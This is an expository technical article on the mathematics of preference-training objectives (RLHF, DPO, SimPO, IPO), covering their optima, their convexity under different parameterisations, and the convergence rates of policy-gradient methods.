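# The optimisation landscape of RLHF, DPO and SimPO objectives

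## Preference objectives and the terms used to describe a loss landscape

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), direct preference optimisation (DPO) and simple preference optimisation (SimPO) are methods for training a language model on human judgements about which of two answers is better. Developers apply them after the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and, usually, after supervised fine-tuning on example answers. Each method condenses the judgements into an objective, a single number that depends on the model's parameters, and training adjusts the parameters in small steps to raise or lower it. The optimisation landscape of a method is the surface formed by plotting the objective over every possible setting of the parameters. Nobody can draw this surface for a network with billions of parameters, but researchers can prove facts about its shape, such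 as that it has a single valley or that it contains flat regions where training stalls.

### Policies, preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

A language model takes a prompt x and writes a response y one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each position it computes a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens gives the probability of the whole response:

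π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) × π(y₂|x, y₁) × … × π(yₘ|x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

Researchers call the model, seen as this distribution over responses, a policy. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, so its distribution covers roughly 10⁵¹⁰ different responses of exactly 100 tokens (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*). Much of the theory studies a tabular policy, a softmax with one free logit for each prompt and response. Real networks compute all their logits from shared weights, so a change aimed at one response also changes the logits of others.

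Preference data consist of triples (x, y_w, y_l): a prompt, the response that a labeller preferred (w for winner) and the one that the labeller passed over (l for loser). People disagree about such comparisons, so a training method needs some account of how the choices come about. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden reward r(x, y) and that

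P(y_w beats y_l | x) = exp r(x, y_w) / [exp r(x, y_w) + exp r(x, y_l)] = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Equal rewards mean an even chance; a gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of winning and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Zeng and colleagues derive the formula from a picture of a noisy judge, who perceives each reward plus an independent random error and picks whichever sum is larger. If the errors follow a standard Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the logistic function comes out exactly.

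The model cannot fit every set of preferences. If most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, one reward per response cannot express that cycle, since r(A) would have to exceed itself. As Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, a pair on which every labeller agrees requires an infinite reward gap, because σ reaches 1 only in the limit.

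### The RLHF objective and its closed-form optimum

RLHF begins by fitting a reward model, often a copy of the fine-tuned language model with an extra layer that outputs one number. The fit minimises

L(r) = −E[log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))],

with E standing for the average over the preference pairs. A pair that the reward model ranks correctly with a gap of 2 costs 0.13, a tie costs 0.69, and a pair that it ranks wrongly by 2 costs 2.13.

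This loss depends only on differences between rewards. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to some prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so the surface is flat in that direction and the data cannot determine a unique reward function. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) groups rewards that differ only by such a prompt-dependent shift into one class, and proves that all rewards in a class lead to the same optimal policy. The ambiguity is therefore harmless, and it makes DPO possible.

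The second stage of RLHF trains the policy. It maximises

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref), with y drawn from π.

Here π_ref is the reference policy, normally the model after supervised fine-tuning, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] over responses drawn from π. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. The weight β sets how strongly the objective penalises divergence from π_ref. Rafailov and colleagues include this penalty because the reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it was trained on, and because without it the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

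If π may be any distribution whatever, this maximisation has an exact solution, and the derivation takes a few lines. Fix a prompt and leave it out of the notation. Dividing J by β and gathering everything under one logarithm gives

J(π)/β = −Σ π(y) log[ π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)) ],

where the sum runs over all responses. The denominator is almost a probability distribution, except that its values need not add up to 1. Let Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) be their total, and define

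π⋆(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Substituting this back yields

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π⋆).

The term β log Z does not involve π, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π⋆. The unique optimum is therefore π⋆, which is the reference probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and normalised. Any other policy π has an objective value lower by exactly β KL(π‖π⋆), so maximising the objective is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence from the fixed policy π⋆.

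A smaller β makes the optimal policy favour high-reward answers more strongly. Suppose the reference policy π_ref gives a dull answer probability 0.9 and a good answer probability 0.1, and the reward model scores them 0 and 1. The optimal policy then gives the good answer probability 0.23 at β = 1, 0.45 at β = 0.5, and 0.9996 at β = 0.1. A response with zero probability under π_ref keeps zero probability however large its reward.

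The formula is hard to use in practice because computing Z means summing over all 10⁵¹⁰ responses, and a network with shared weights may have no parameter setting that reproduces π⋆. Practitioners therefore search for a good policy by taking gradient steps on sampled responses. The dominant algorithm in early large-scale RLHF systems was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). PPO samples responses from the current policy and scores each one with the reward model, minus the drift penalty. A second network, the critic, predicts the score, and PPO compares the prediction with the actual score to estimate how much better or worse than expected each token was. PPO then raises the probability of the better tokens and lowers that of the worse ones, with a clipping rule that discourages large updates, as Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025)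 explain in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*.

### How DPO follows from the optimum

DPO does away with the separate reward model by running the closed form backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π⋆(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

Z(x) is still impossible to compute, but it depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference β log Z(x) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

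r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = β log[π⋆(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π⋆(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)].

What remains contains nothing but probabilities that the two models can output. Rafailov and colleagues put the trainable policy π in the place of π⋆ and fit it to the data exactly as one would fit a reward model:

L_DPO(π) = −E[ log σ( β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] ) ]

The quantity β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] is the implicit reward of a response, and the expression inside σ is the margin of the pair. Training normally starts from π = π_ref, where every margin is zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If π_ref gives every response some probability, each class of equivalent rewards contains exactly one member of the form β log(π/π_ref), so the substitution loses no reward function, up to equivalence. This theorem and the derivation both allow π to be any distribution. DPO and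 RLHF have the same best policy only under further conditions, which *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) argues can fail.

A positive margin means that the preferred response has become more likely relative to the dispreferred one than it was under the reference policy, but it may still be the less likely of the two. For example, a reference policy might give the preferred response probability 0.01 and the dispreferred one 0.20, and the trained policy might give them 0.02 and 0.10. The implicit rewards are then β log 2 and −β log 2, so the margin is positive, but the trained policy is still five times as likely to produce the dispreferred response.

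Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, object to precisely this mismatch between the quantity in training and the likelihood that guides generation. Their loss drops the reference policy and scores a response by its average log-probability per token:

L_SimPO(π) = −E[ log σ( (β/|y_w|) log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l|x) − γ ) ],

where |y| is the number of tokens in y and γ > 0 is a target margin by which the winner should lead. The averaging is there because every extra token multiplies the probability of a response by a number below 1, so raw log-probabilities penalise length. β has a different job here. It only scales the scores, since the loss contains no KL penalty for it to weigh, and Meng and colleagues recommend values of 2.0 to 2.5, against the default of 0.1 in the DPO paper. They do report that the trained policy stays fairly close to its starting point, and they credit a small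 learning rate and varied data, among other things. Closeness in SimPO is thus a product of how one trains, and nothing in the objective asks for it.

Identity preference optimisation (IPO), from Azar and colleagues, keeps the reference policy and replaces the logistic curve with a square:

L_IPO(π) = E[ ( log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] − 1/(2β) )² ]

Multiplying the bracket by β shows that IPO pulls the margin of each pair towards one half, from above as well as from below.

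### The shape of a function

The terms used to describe a loss landscape come from the mathematics of minimisation. Here θ denotes the parameters and f(θ) the quantity to minimise, which is −J for RLHF.

The gradient ∇f(θ) is the list of slopes of f, one per parameter. It points in the direction of steepest ascent, so gradient descent steps the other way, θ ← θ − η∇f(θ), with a step size η. For DPO, with m for the margin of a pair, the gradient works out as

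∇L_DPO = −β E[ σ(−m) (∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x)) ].

Each step raises the log-probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser. The weight on each step is σ(−m), where m is the margin, and it falls from ½ at the start of training to 0.007 when m reaches 5.

The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives and measures how the slope changes. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. An eigenvalue is positive where the surface bends upwards along its direction, negative where it bends downwards, and zero where it does neither. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never falls below the graph, which means that f(λa + (1−λ)b) ≤ λf(a) + (1−λ)f(b) for all a and b and every λ between 0 and 1. For a smooth function, this is equivalent to having no negative Hessian eigenvalues anywhere. Strong convexity requires every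 eigenvalue to stay above some fixed μ > 0.

A stationary point is a parameter setting where ∇f(θ) = 0, so gradient descent does not move from it. It can be the global minimum, a local minimum with a lower point elsewhere, or a saddle, such as the origin of f(a, b) = a² − b², which is a minimum along a and a maximum along b. In a convex function every stationary point is a global minimum, which is the main reason people care about convexity. On a plateau the gradient is tiny but not zero, so theorems about stationary points do not rule plateaus out, and training can spend a very long time on one.

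Strong convexity is too much to ask of a softmax policy. Adding the same constant to all the logits leaves every probability as it was, so in the logits of a tabular policy there is always a direction with no curvature at all. The theory leans instead on an inequality that Boris Polyak and Stanisław Łojasiewicz published separately in 1963:

½‖∇f(θ)‖² ≥ μ(f(θ) − f_min) for all θ and some μ > 0,

where f_min is the lowest value of f. In words, the surface must be steep wherever it is far above its minimum. The inequality excludes plateaus high up, and it makes every stationary point a global minimum, since a zero on the left forces a zero on the right. It permits flat valley floors with many equally good solutions, and it does not require convexity. Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2016), in *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition*, give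 the example θ² + 3 sin²θ, a wavy bowl that satisfies the inequality with μ = 1/32. It bends downwards around θ = π/2, but its slope, 2θ + 3 sin 2θ, vanishes only at zero.

Proving the inequality for a given objective can be hard. In their retrospective *The Polyak-Łojasiewicz Paper*, Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2026) note that the sum of two functions that satisfy it need not satisfy it. A loss averaged over thousands of preference pairs may therefore not satisfy the inequality even if the loss on each pair does. According to their 2016 paper, the logistic regression loss satisfies it only on bounded regions. The reward-model and DPO losses have the same logistic form. The losses of typical deep networks do not satisfy it, because they have stationary points that are not optimal. Łojasiewicz's original result is weaker but much broader, since it gives some version of the inequality, possibly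 with a different exponent, near any stationary point of an analytic function.

### Where the optimum is, whether training reaches it, and how fast

Claims about preference objectives often conflate where the optimum is, whether gradient steps reach it, and how many steps that takes. The following functions show that even with a single parameter, one of these may not determine the others under gradient descent with small steps.

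| Function | Where the minimum is | Do gradient steps reach it? | How the error shrinks over k steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ² + 3 sin²θ | at 0 | yes, from any start | by a constant factor per step |
| θ⁴ | at 0 | yes, from any start | roughly as 1/k² |
| (θ² − 1)² + θ/2 | near −1.06 | only from starts below about 0.13; others end near 0.93 | by a constant factor, once inside a valley |
| log(1 + e^(−θ)) | nowhere: the function falls towards 0 for ever | θ grows without limit | roughly as 1/k |

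Linear convergence means that the error shrinks by a constant factor per step, and the Łojasiewicz inequality guarantees it for gradient descent on smooth functions. If no curvature exceeds L in size and the step size is 1/L, one step lowers f by at least ‖∇f‖²/(2L). By the inequality, this decrease is at least μ/L times the remaining error, so after k steps the error is at most (1 − μ/L)^k times its initial value. Among smooth functions, the inequality is also necessary for linear convergence, according to *Conditions for linear convergence of the gradient method for non-convex optimization* (Abbaszadehpeivasti, de Klerk and Zamani, 2022). These rates are worst-case guarantees and can be very pessimistic. For the wavy bowl, L is 8 and the bound guarantees a reduction to 1% of the initial error in just under 1,200 steps, but gradient descent from θ = 2 needs only five. Training on random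 batches of data weakens the guarantee. Karimi and colleagues prove that, with a constant step size, the error then shrinks linearly only down to a floor proportional to that step size.

For RLHF, π⋆ gives the location of the optimum for an unrestricted policy but does not determine the other two matters. In an early experiment in 2023, Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews, with DPO and with PPO, and plotted each run's reward against its divergence from the reference policy. On their derivation both methods optimise the same objective, but DPO reached higher reward at every level of divergence, even when PPO had access to the true reward function. A test of one small model on one task is little evidence about which method is better, but it does show that two training runs with the same optimum can produce different results.

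## Convexity in probabilities, in logits and in network weights

Two objectives with the same optimum can have very different shapes away from it. Whether an objective is convex depends on the variables used to express it. The network's weights determine the logits, and the logits determine the probabilities of responses, so the same objective can be treated as a function of any of the three. It may be convex in one and not in another, because only linear changes of variables are guaranteed to preserve convexity. For example, f(x) = x is convex, but substituting x = u³ gives a function that curves downwards for negative u and upwards for positive u, so it is not convex in u. For an objective that training maximises, the relevant property is concavity (f is concave if −f is convex).

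### An example with two responses

Suppose that a prompt has only two possible responses, a good one with reward 1 and a bad one with reward 0. The reference policy gives each of them probability ½, and β = 0.1. Let z be the logit of the good response minus the logit of the bad one, so that the policy produces the good response with probability p = σ(z). The RLHF objective is then

J = p − β[p log 2p + (1−p) log 2(1−p)].

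Its slope in p is 1 − β log[p/(1−p)], which equals 1 − βz. Since dp/dz = p(1−p), the chain rule gives

dJ/dz = p(1−p)(1 − βz).

For DPO, imagine an unlimited supply of comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry model, so that the good response wins a share σ(1) of them, or 73%. The reference is uniform, so the margin of the good response over the bad one is βz. The average loss over such a supply, known as the population loss, is

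L = −σ(1) log σ(βz) − σ(−1) log σ(−βz), with dL/dz = β(σ(βz) − σ(1)).

Both slopes vanish only at z = 10, where p = 0.99995. The table compares L with −J, so that lower is better for both.

| z | p | Slope of −J | Slope of L | Curvature of −J | Curvature of L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.00005 | −0.00009 | −0.046 | −0.00009 | 0.0020 |
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.023 | 0.025 | 0.0025 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0 | 0 | 0.0000045 | 0.0020 |

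The scale of an objective is arbitrary, so the change within a column is more informative than the gap between columns. Between z = 0 and z = −10, the slope of L doubles while the slope of −J shrinks by a factor of about 2,750.

At the optimum, the curvature of −J is βp(1−p) and that of L is β²σ(1)σ(−1), which is about 430 times larger. RLHF averages over the policy's own responses, and the optimal policy produces the bad response about once in 22,000 draws. In the labelled comparisons that DPO averages over, the bad response is preferred 27% of the time.

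Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, show that the general form of the RLHF curvature at an optimum the policy class can reach is β times the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly small parameter changes alter the policy's distribution. They state this identity for all parameter values, but their proof covers only the optimum. The identity cannot hold everywhere, because Fisher information is never negative and −J has negative curvature at z = −10.

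### RLHF is concave in probabilities but not in logits

For one prompt, the RLHF objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y)[r(y) + β log π_ref(y)] − β Σ π(y) log π(y).

The first sum is linear in π. In the second, each term has the form t log t, whose second derivative 1/t is positive, so subtracting the sum makes J strictly concave in the probabilities. Strict concavity gives a second proof that π⋆ is the only optimum, set out in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026). The proof requires only that the first sum be linear, so other quantities can replace the reward. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) applies the same reasoning to the probability that one policy's response beats another's.

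In the example, the curvature of J in p is −β/(p(1−p)), which is −0.4 at p = ½ and about −2,200 at the optimum. The optimum is therefore a sharp peak when J is plotted against p, although it is almost flat when J is plotted against z.

J is concave in π, so if a coin flip decides which of two models answers, J for the combined policy is at least the average of J for the two models. Gradient training does not mix models in this way. Mixing the policies at z = 0 and z = 10 equally gives p = 0.75, but averaging their logits gives z = 5 and p = 0.993.

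J is never concave in the logits of a tabular policy if the number of responses is finite and at least two. A non-constant concave function must decrease without bound in some direction. J is not constant, but it is bounded below, because the expected reward is at least the lowest reward and the divergence is at most the logarithm of 1/(smallest reference probability). In the example, J stays between −0.07 and 0.93 and is convex for z below about −0.2 and above about 11. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, had already shown by a numerical example that expected reward alone can be non-concave in softmax logits. They note that adding an entropy bonus, which amounts to a KL penalty towards a uniform reference, does not remove the non-concavity.

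The usual penalty, KL(π‖π_ref), levels off as the policy becomes extreme, and in the two-response example it never exceeds log 2. The reverse divergence, KL(π_ref‖π), is convex in the parameters of a log-linear policy, and *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment* (2026) adds it to an online training objective to gain curvature. Replacing the usual penalty with the reverse divergence in the two-response example would make the objective concave in z at any weight of at least 1, but at weight 1 the optimal probability of the good response would drop from 0.99995 to 0.71.

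### DPO is convex in logits but not in probabilities

In a tabular policy, log π(y|x) is the logit of y minus a normaliser, the logarithm of the sum of all the exponentiated logits for that prompt. Both responses in a pair share the normaliser, so it cancels in the margin. A log-linear policy computes each logit as ⟨θ, ψ(x, y)⟩, the inner product of the parameters with a fixed vector of features, and the same cancellation leaves

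m = β(⟨θ, v⟩ − b), where v = ψ(x, y_w) − ψ(x, y_l) and b = log[π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)].

The tabular policy is the special case with one indicator feature per prompt and response. Apart from a constant, then, the margin is linear in θ. The function −log σ(m) is convex, because its second derivative is σ(m)σ(−m) > 0. A convex function of a linear expression is convex, and so is an average of convex functions, which proves that the DPO loss is convex in θ. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, write out the Hessian for one pair as

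β²σ(m)σ(−m) v vᵀ.

The curvature of the loss along a direction u is β²σ(m)σ(−m)⟨u, v⟩². This is never negative, so the loss is convex, but it is zero when u is perpendicular to v. Convexity alone does not guarantee that a minimum exists or that it is unique.

Wrong or contradictory labels can move the minimum of this loss, but they cannot make it non-convex. As Yang and colleagues point out, swapping the winner and the loser of a pair changes the pair's gradient by βv for every θ. The swap therefore adds a linear function to the loss, which does not change its curvature.

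Plotted against probabilities, the same loss loses its convexity. *3D-Properties* (2024) writes it for one pair as

ℓ = log(1 + [π_ref(y_w) π(y_l) / (π_ref(y_l) π(y_w))]^β).

If π(y_w) is fixed and π(y_l) varies, with a third response's probability changing to keep the total at 1, the second derivative of the loss with respect to π(y_l) has the sign of β − 1 − e^(−m). This is negative everywhere for β up to 1, and negative for larger β when m is sufficiently negative, so no value of β makes the loss convex in the probabilities. This argument doesn't apply when there are only two responses, but the population loss in the worked example is still concave between p ≈ 0.56 and p ≈ 0.9999.

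The slope of the loss with respect to π(y_l) is βσ(−m)/π(y_l), which for β below 1 grows without limit as the rejected response's probability approaches zero. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) argues from the concavity of the logarithm that the rejected response can come to dominate training. The loss's shape in probabilities alone does not establish this, because gradient steps do not act on probabilities directly. With tabular logits, a gradient step raises the chosen response's logit and lowers the rejected response's logit by the same amount, proportional to βσ(−m). *3D-Properties* likewise finds gradients of similar scale for the two responses when it differentiates with respect to token logits.

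Papers do not always name the variables when they call a problem convex. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) write the IPO loss as a minimisation over π and call the problem convex. The loss is convex in the logits because every term is the square of a linear expression in them, but it is not always convex in π.

### Token-by-token models

A language model has a separate softmax for each position in a response, and convexity fails even if every possible context has its own free logits. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) divides a pair at the first token where the responses differ. If "It is safe" is the winner and "It was safe" is the loser, the opening "It" has the same probability in both, so it drops out of the margin. The tokens "is" and "was" come from the same softmax, so their normalisers cancel and leave a difference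 of logits. The final "safe" follows "It is" in one response and "It was" in the other. These contexts have different logits, so both normalisers stay in the margin.

The log-probability of a token is its logit minus a normaliser that is convex in the logits, so the log-probability is concave. The winner's later tokens therefore add a concave part to the margin. This does no harm, because −log σ is convex and decreasing, and such a function of a concave one is convex. The loser's later tokens enter with a minus sign and add a convex part, for which no such rule holds. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) models the rejected response in a similar way, as gradient descent on a negated cross-entropy. (Cross-entropy, the ordinary loss for predicting text, is the negative log-probability of the observed token.)

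A single logit is enough to show the failure. Suppose that the loser's last token has only one alternative, that the reference policy gives each probability ½, and that every other probability stays at its reference value. Let u be the logit of the loser's token minus the logit of the alternative. Then

m = −β log(2σ(u)) and ℓ = log(1 + (2σ(u))^β).

With β = 0.1, this loss rises from 0 at very negative u to 0.73 at very positive u. It is not convex, because a convex function that is bounded on the whole real line must be constant. Its curvature is −0.012 at u = 0, where training starts.

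Other parameters can restore the logistic form. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) does this for sequential decision problems by making the occupancy measure log-linear. The occupancy measure records how often a policy visits each combination of situation and action, which for a language model would be a context and the next token. The parameters must then be limited to values whose occupancy measure some policy can produce, and these values are not guaranteed to form a convex set. The construction is of theoretical interest, because language models output next-token probabilities rather than occupancy measures.

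### The DPO Hessian for a neural network

Now let the margin be any smooth function of the network's weights. Differentiating the gradient for one pair, −σ(−m)∇m, gives

∇²ℓ = σ(m)σ(−m) ∇m∇mᵀ − σ(−m) ∇²m.

*Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024) and *LSC-DPO* (Qu, Han and colleagues, 2026) both derive this formula. The ∇m∇mᵀ term is never negative in any direction. Optimisation researchers call it the Gauss–Newton term, and it keeps the curvature of the loss but drops that of the model (*The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs*, 2025). The ∇²m term comes from the curvature of the model. It is zero for tabular and log-linear policies, and in a network it can have either sign. In the single-logit example above, the Gauss–Newton term is 0.0006 and the model term is −0.0125.

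Both ∇m and ∇²m are proportional to β, so the Gauss–Newton term scales with β² and the model term with β. Lowering β at a given margin therefore gives more relative weight to the model term, which can be negative.

The weights on both terms shrink as the margin grows, as does the gradient. Gorbatovski and colleagues suspect that this flattening makes it hard to reverse an early fall in the probabilities of the training responses, and they propose updating the reference policy during training to restore the curvature. How much the surface flattens depends on the margins reached in training. In a DPO run tracked by Qu and colleagues, σ(m)σ(−m) averaged 0.2499 over the first 83 steps and 0.2372 over the rest, so the curvature of the loss in the margin stayed close to its maximum of 0.25.

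Close to a good solution the model term can fade for another reason. Suppose that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model with a true margin m⋆. Averaging over the two possible labels turns the model term into

[σ(m) − σ(m⋆)] ∇²m,

which vanishes where the policy reproduces the true margins. Han and colleagues use this to prove that the population DPO loss is convex in a neighbourhood of a realisable optimum. Their theorem covers smooth softmax policies whose comparisons are informative enough to identify the parameters, and further away the loss is, in their words, "non-convex in general". In a finite data set with one label per pair, the cancellation is only approximate and improves with the number of pairs. Measurements on trained language models often find curvature of both signs, at least in the final layer, according to *Learning Where It Matters* (2026).

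### Non-convexity without bad local optima

A non-convex function can have no stationary points other than global minima; θ² + 3 sin²θ is an example. For preference objectives, a general argument often settles whether other stationary points exist. If the objective is g(φ(θ)), where φ is a change of variables with derivative matrix D, its gradient in θ is Dᵀ∇g. When D is invertible, this gradient is zero only where ∇g is zero, so the change of variables can make the objective non-convex but cannot create a stationary point.

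For RLHF with a tabular policy, fixing one logit per prompt removes the common shift and makes softmax an invertible map from logits to positive probabilities. J is not concave everywhere in the logits, but it is strictly concave in the probabilities, so π⋆ is its only stationary point in either parameterisation. For expected reward without a penalty, Mei and colleagues prove that exact gradient ascent on tabular softmax logits converges to the global optimum.

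The argument also applies to DPO in a token-by-token model with free logits for every context. If responses have a maximum length, this model can represent the same policies as a table with one logit per complete response, and the translation between them is invertible. The loss is convex in the logits of complete responses, so every stationary point in the token logits is a global minimum, even though the curvature can be negative at the start of training.

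The theory behind DPO does not require the loss to be convex in the margin either. *DPO Unchained* (2025) connects DPO-like losses to models of human choice and requires only that the loss be strictly monotone in the margin. If the loss is smooth and its slope in the margin is never zero, the loss on a single pair has stationary points only where ∇m = 0.

The map from a network's weights to its logits is generally not invertible, so Dᵀ∇g can be zero where ∇g is not. This is sometimes harmless. If z = w₁w₂ in the two-response example, as in a network with two weights in series, both objectives gain a new stationary point at w₁ = w₂ = 0, but it is a saddle because increasing both weights together improves both J and L.

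The outcome is worse with z = 3w − w³, which has a local peak of 2 at w = 1. Gradient training from w = 0 with small steps climbs to that peak and stops, with p = 0.88. The optimum, z = 10, is in the other direction, at w ≈ −2.6. RLHF and DPO both stop at w = 1, although the RLHF objective is non-concave in z and the DPO objective is convex, because the local peak comes from the map from w to z.

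## Convergence of policy gradient and PPO on the RLHF objective

For a tabular policy, π⋆ is the only stationary point of the RLHF objective, but gradient steps can still take a very long time to reach it. Results on policy gradient methods give bounds on that time. Policy gradient is gradient ascent on the expected reward of the policy's own actions, and most theorems about it concern general decision problems, in which an agent moves between states, chooses actions and collects rewards. Text generation can be treated as such a problem in two ways. If the prompt is the state and the whole response is one action, the problem ends after a single step. If each token is an action, the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the problem lasts one step per token.

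### The gradient for a tabular policy

Take whole responses as actions and fix one prompt. Write θ_i for the logit of response i, π_i for its probability and ref_i for its probability under the reference policy. The objective is then J = Σ π_j u_j, where

u_j = r_j − β log(π_j/ref_j)

is the reward of response j minus its share of the penalty. Raising θ_i increases π_i by π_i(1 − π_i) per unit and lowers every other π_j by π_i π_j. It also changes the logarithms inside the u_j, but these changes add up to −β times the change in the total probability, which is zero. That leaves

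∂J/∂θ_i = π_i (r_i − β log(π_i/ref_i) − J).

Gradient ascent therefore raises the logits of responses whose penalised reward is above the current average J and lowers those of responses below it. With finite logits every π_i is positive, so the gradient is zero only if every response's penalised reward equals J. Solving for the probability gives π_i = ref_i exp((r_i − J)/β), which is π⋆ with J = β log Z, so π⋆ is the only stationary policy with finite logits.

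The formula also gives the size of the gradient elsewhere. Let θ⋆ be the logits of π⋆ and let d_i = θ⋆_i − θ_i be the remaining error in logit i. Substituting the closed form of π⋆ turns the gradient into

∂J/∂θ_i = β π_i (d_i − Σ π_j d_j).

Each logit's step is proportional to the probability of the response multiplied by the difference between that logit's error and the policy's average error. Gradient ascent therefore barely corrects a logit that is far too low if the policy almost never produces the response.

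### Rates with and without the penalty

Mei and colleagues express this weakness as a Łojasiewicz inequality whose constant changes from point to point, which they call non-uniform. For expected reward without a penalty, with one best response, they prove

‖∇J‖ ≥ π(best) × gap,

where the gap is the best possible reward minus the policy's expected reward. No cleverer proof could remove the factor π(best). With rewards of 5, 4 and 4 and probabilities of 2ε, ½ − 2ε and ½, the gap is 1 − 2ε, but the length of the gradient is at most 3ε.

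If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the curvature of the expected reward never exceeds 5/2, so a gradient step of size 2/5 raises the expected reward by at least ‖∇J‖²/5. Let c be the lowest probability that the policy gives the best response during training. Each step reduces the gap between the expected reward and the best reward by at least c²/5 times the square of the gap, so after t steps the gap is at most 5/(c²t). Mei and colleagues prove that c is always positive, and that for large t the gap is at least Δ²/(6t), where Δ is the difference between the best reward and the second best. Without a penalty, a proof can therefore improve only the constants in the 1/t rate.

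The constants depend heavily on the starting policy. In one of their examples, the rewards are 1, 0.9 and 0.1. Training that started from probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94 came close to the optimum within 100 steps. When they swapped the first two probabilities, the policy first moved towards the response worth 0.9 and took more than 7,000 steps to move away from it.

Adding an entropy bonus of weight β changes the inequality to

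‖∇J‖ ≥ √(2β) × (smallest π_i) × √gap.

The gap in this formula is how far the penalised objective is below its optimum. Near the optimum, the square root of the gap is much larger than the gap itself, so the gradient stays large enough to be useful for longer. Squaring both sides gives the ordinary Łojasiewicz inequality with μ = β(smallest π_i)². Because π⋆ gives every response positive probability, the smallest π_i stays above some positive value throughout training, and the error converges to zero at a linear rate. Mei and colleagues also prove that each step multiplies the error in the logits by at most 1 − ηβ(smallest π_i) if ηβ ≤ 1. The KL penalty is an entropy bonus applied to the modified reward r_i + β log ref_i, so their argument also applies to RLHF, with constants that depend on the reference policy. They consider it a drawback that the regularised optimum differs from the reward-maximising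 policy, but in RLHF the regularised optimum is the target.

For a language model, these guarantees are far too weak to be useful in practice. Among 10⁵¹⁰ possible responses, the least likely one has a probability of at most 10⁻⁵¹⁰, so the guaranteed reduction in logit error per step is no more than that fraction. Without the penalty, starting from a uniform policy over K responses, the bound on the gap is 5K²/t, which drops below 1 only after about 5 × 10¹⁰²⁰ steps. Training can converge much faster than this, because the logit error of a response that is very unlikely under both π and π⋆ hardly affects J. But training is slow to correct the error for a good response that the reference policy rarely produces, and that error does affect J. A small β can also slow convergence near the optimum, since it makes the less rewarding responses rarer under π⋆.

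These theorems assume exact gradients, which would require averaging over all responses. Their multi-step versions also require every state to have a positive probability of being the starting state. Mei and colleagues show why with a set of unconnected one-step problems, where a tabular policy learns nothing in a state from which training never starts. If whole responses are the actions, this only requires every prompt of interest to appear in training. The requirement fails if tokens are the actions, because a training episode starts from a prompt and never from a half-written response.

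### Natural policy gradient

Written for all logits at once, the gradient of the RLHF objective is

∇J = βF(θ⋆ − θ),

where F is the Fisher information matrix of the tabular policy. Its diagonal entries are π_i(1 − π_i) and its other entries are −π_i π_j. The vector θ⋆ − θ points straight at the optimum, but F distorts it by shrinking the components that belong to rare responses. Natural policy gradient multiplies the gradient by the inverse of F before each step (strictly a pseudo-inverse, because adding a constant to all logits changes nothing). The distortion cancels, and the update becomes

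θ ← θ + ηβ(θ⋆ − θ).

Each step multiplies the remaining error by 1 − ηβ, regardless of the policy's probabilities. The new policy is proportional to π^(1−ηβ) × (π⋆)^(ηβ), a weighted geometric average of the old policy π and the optimal policy π⋆. With a step size of η = 1/β, the policy reaches the optimum in one step.

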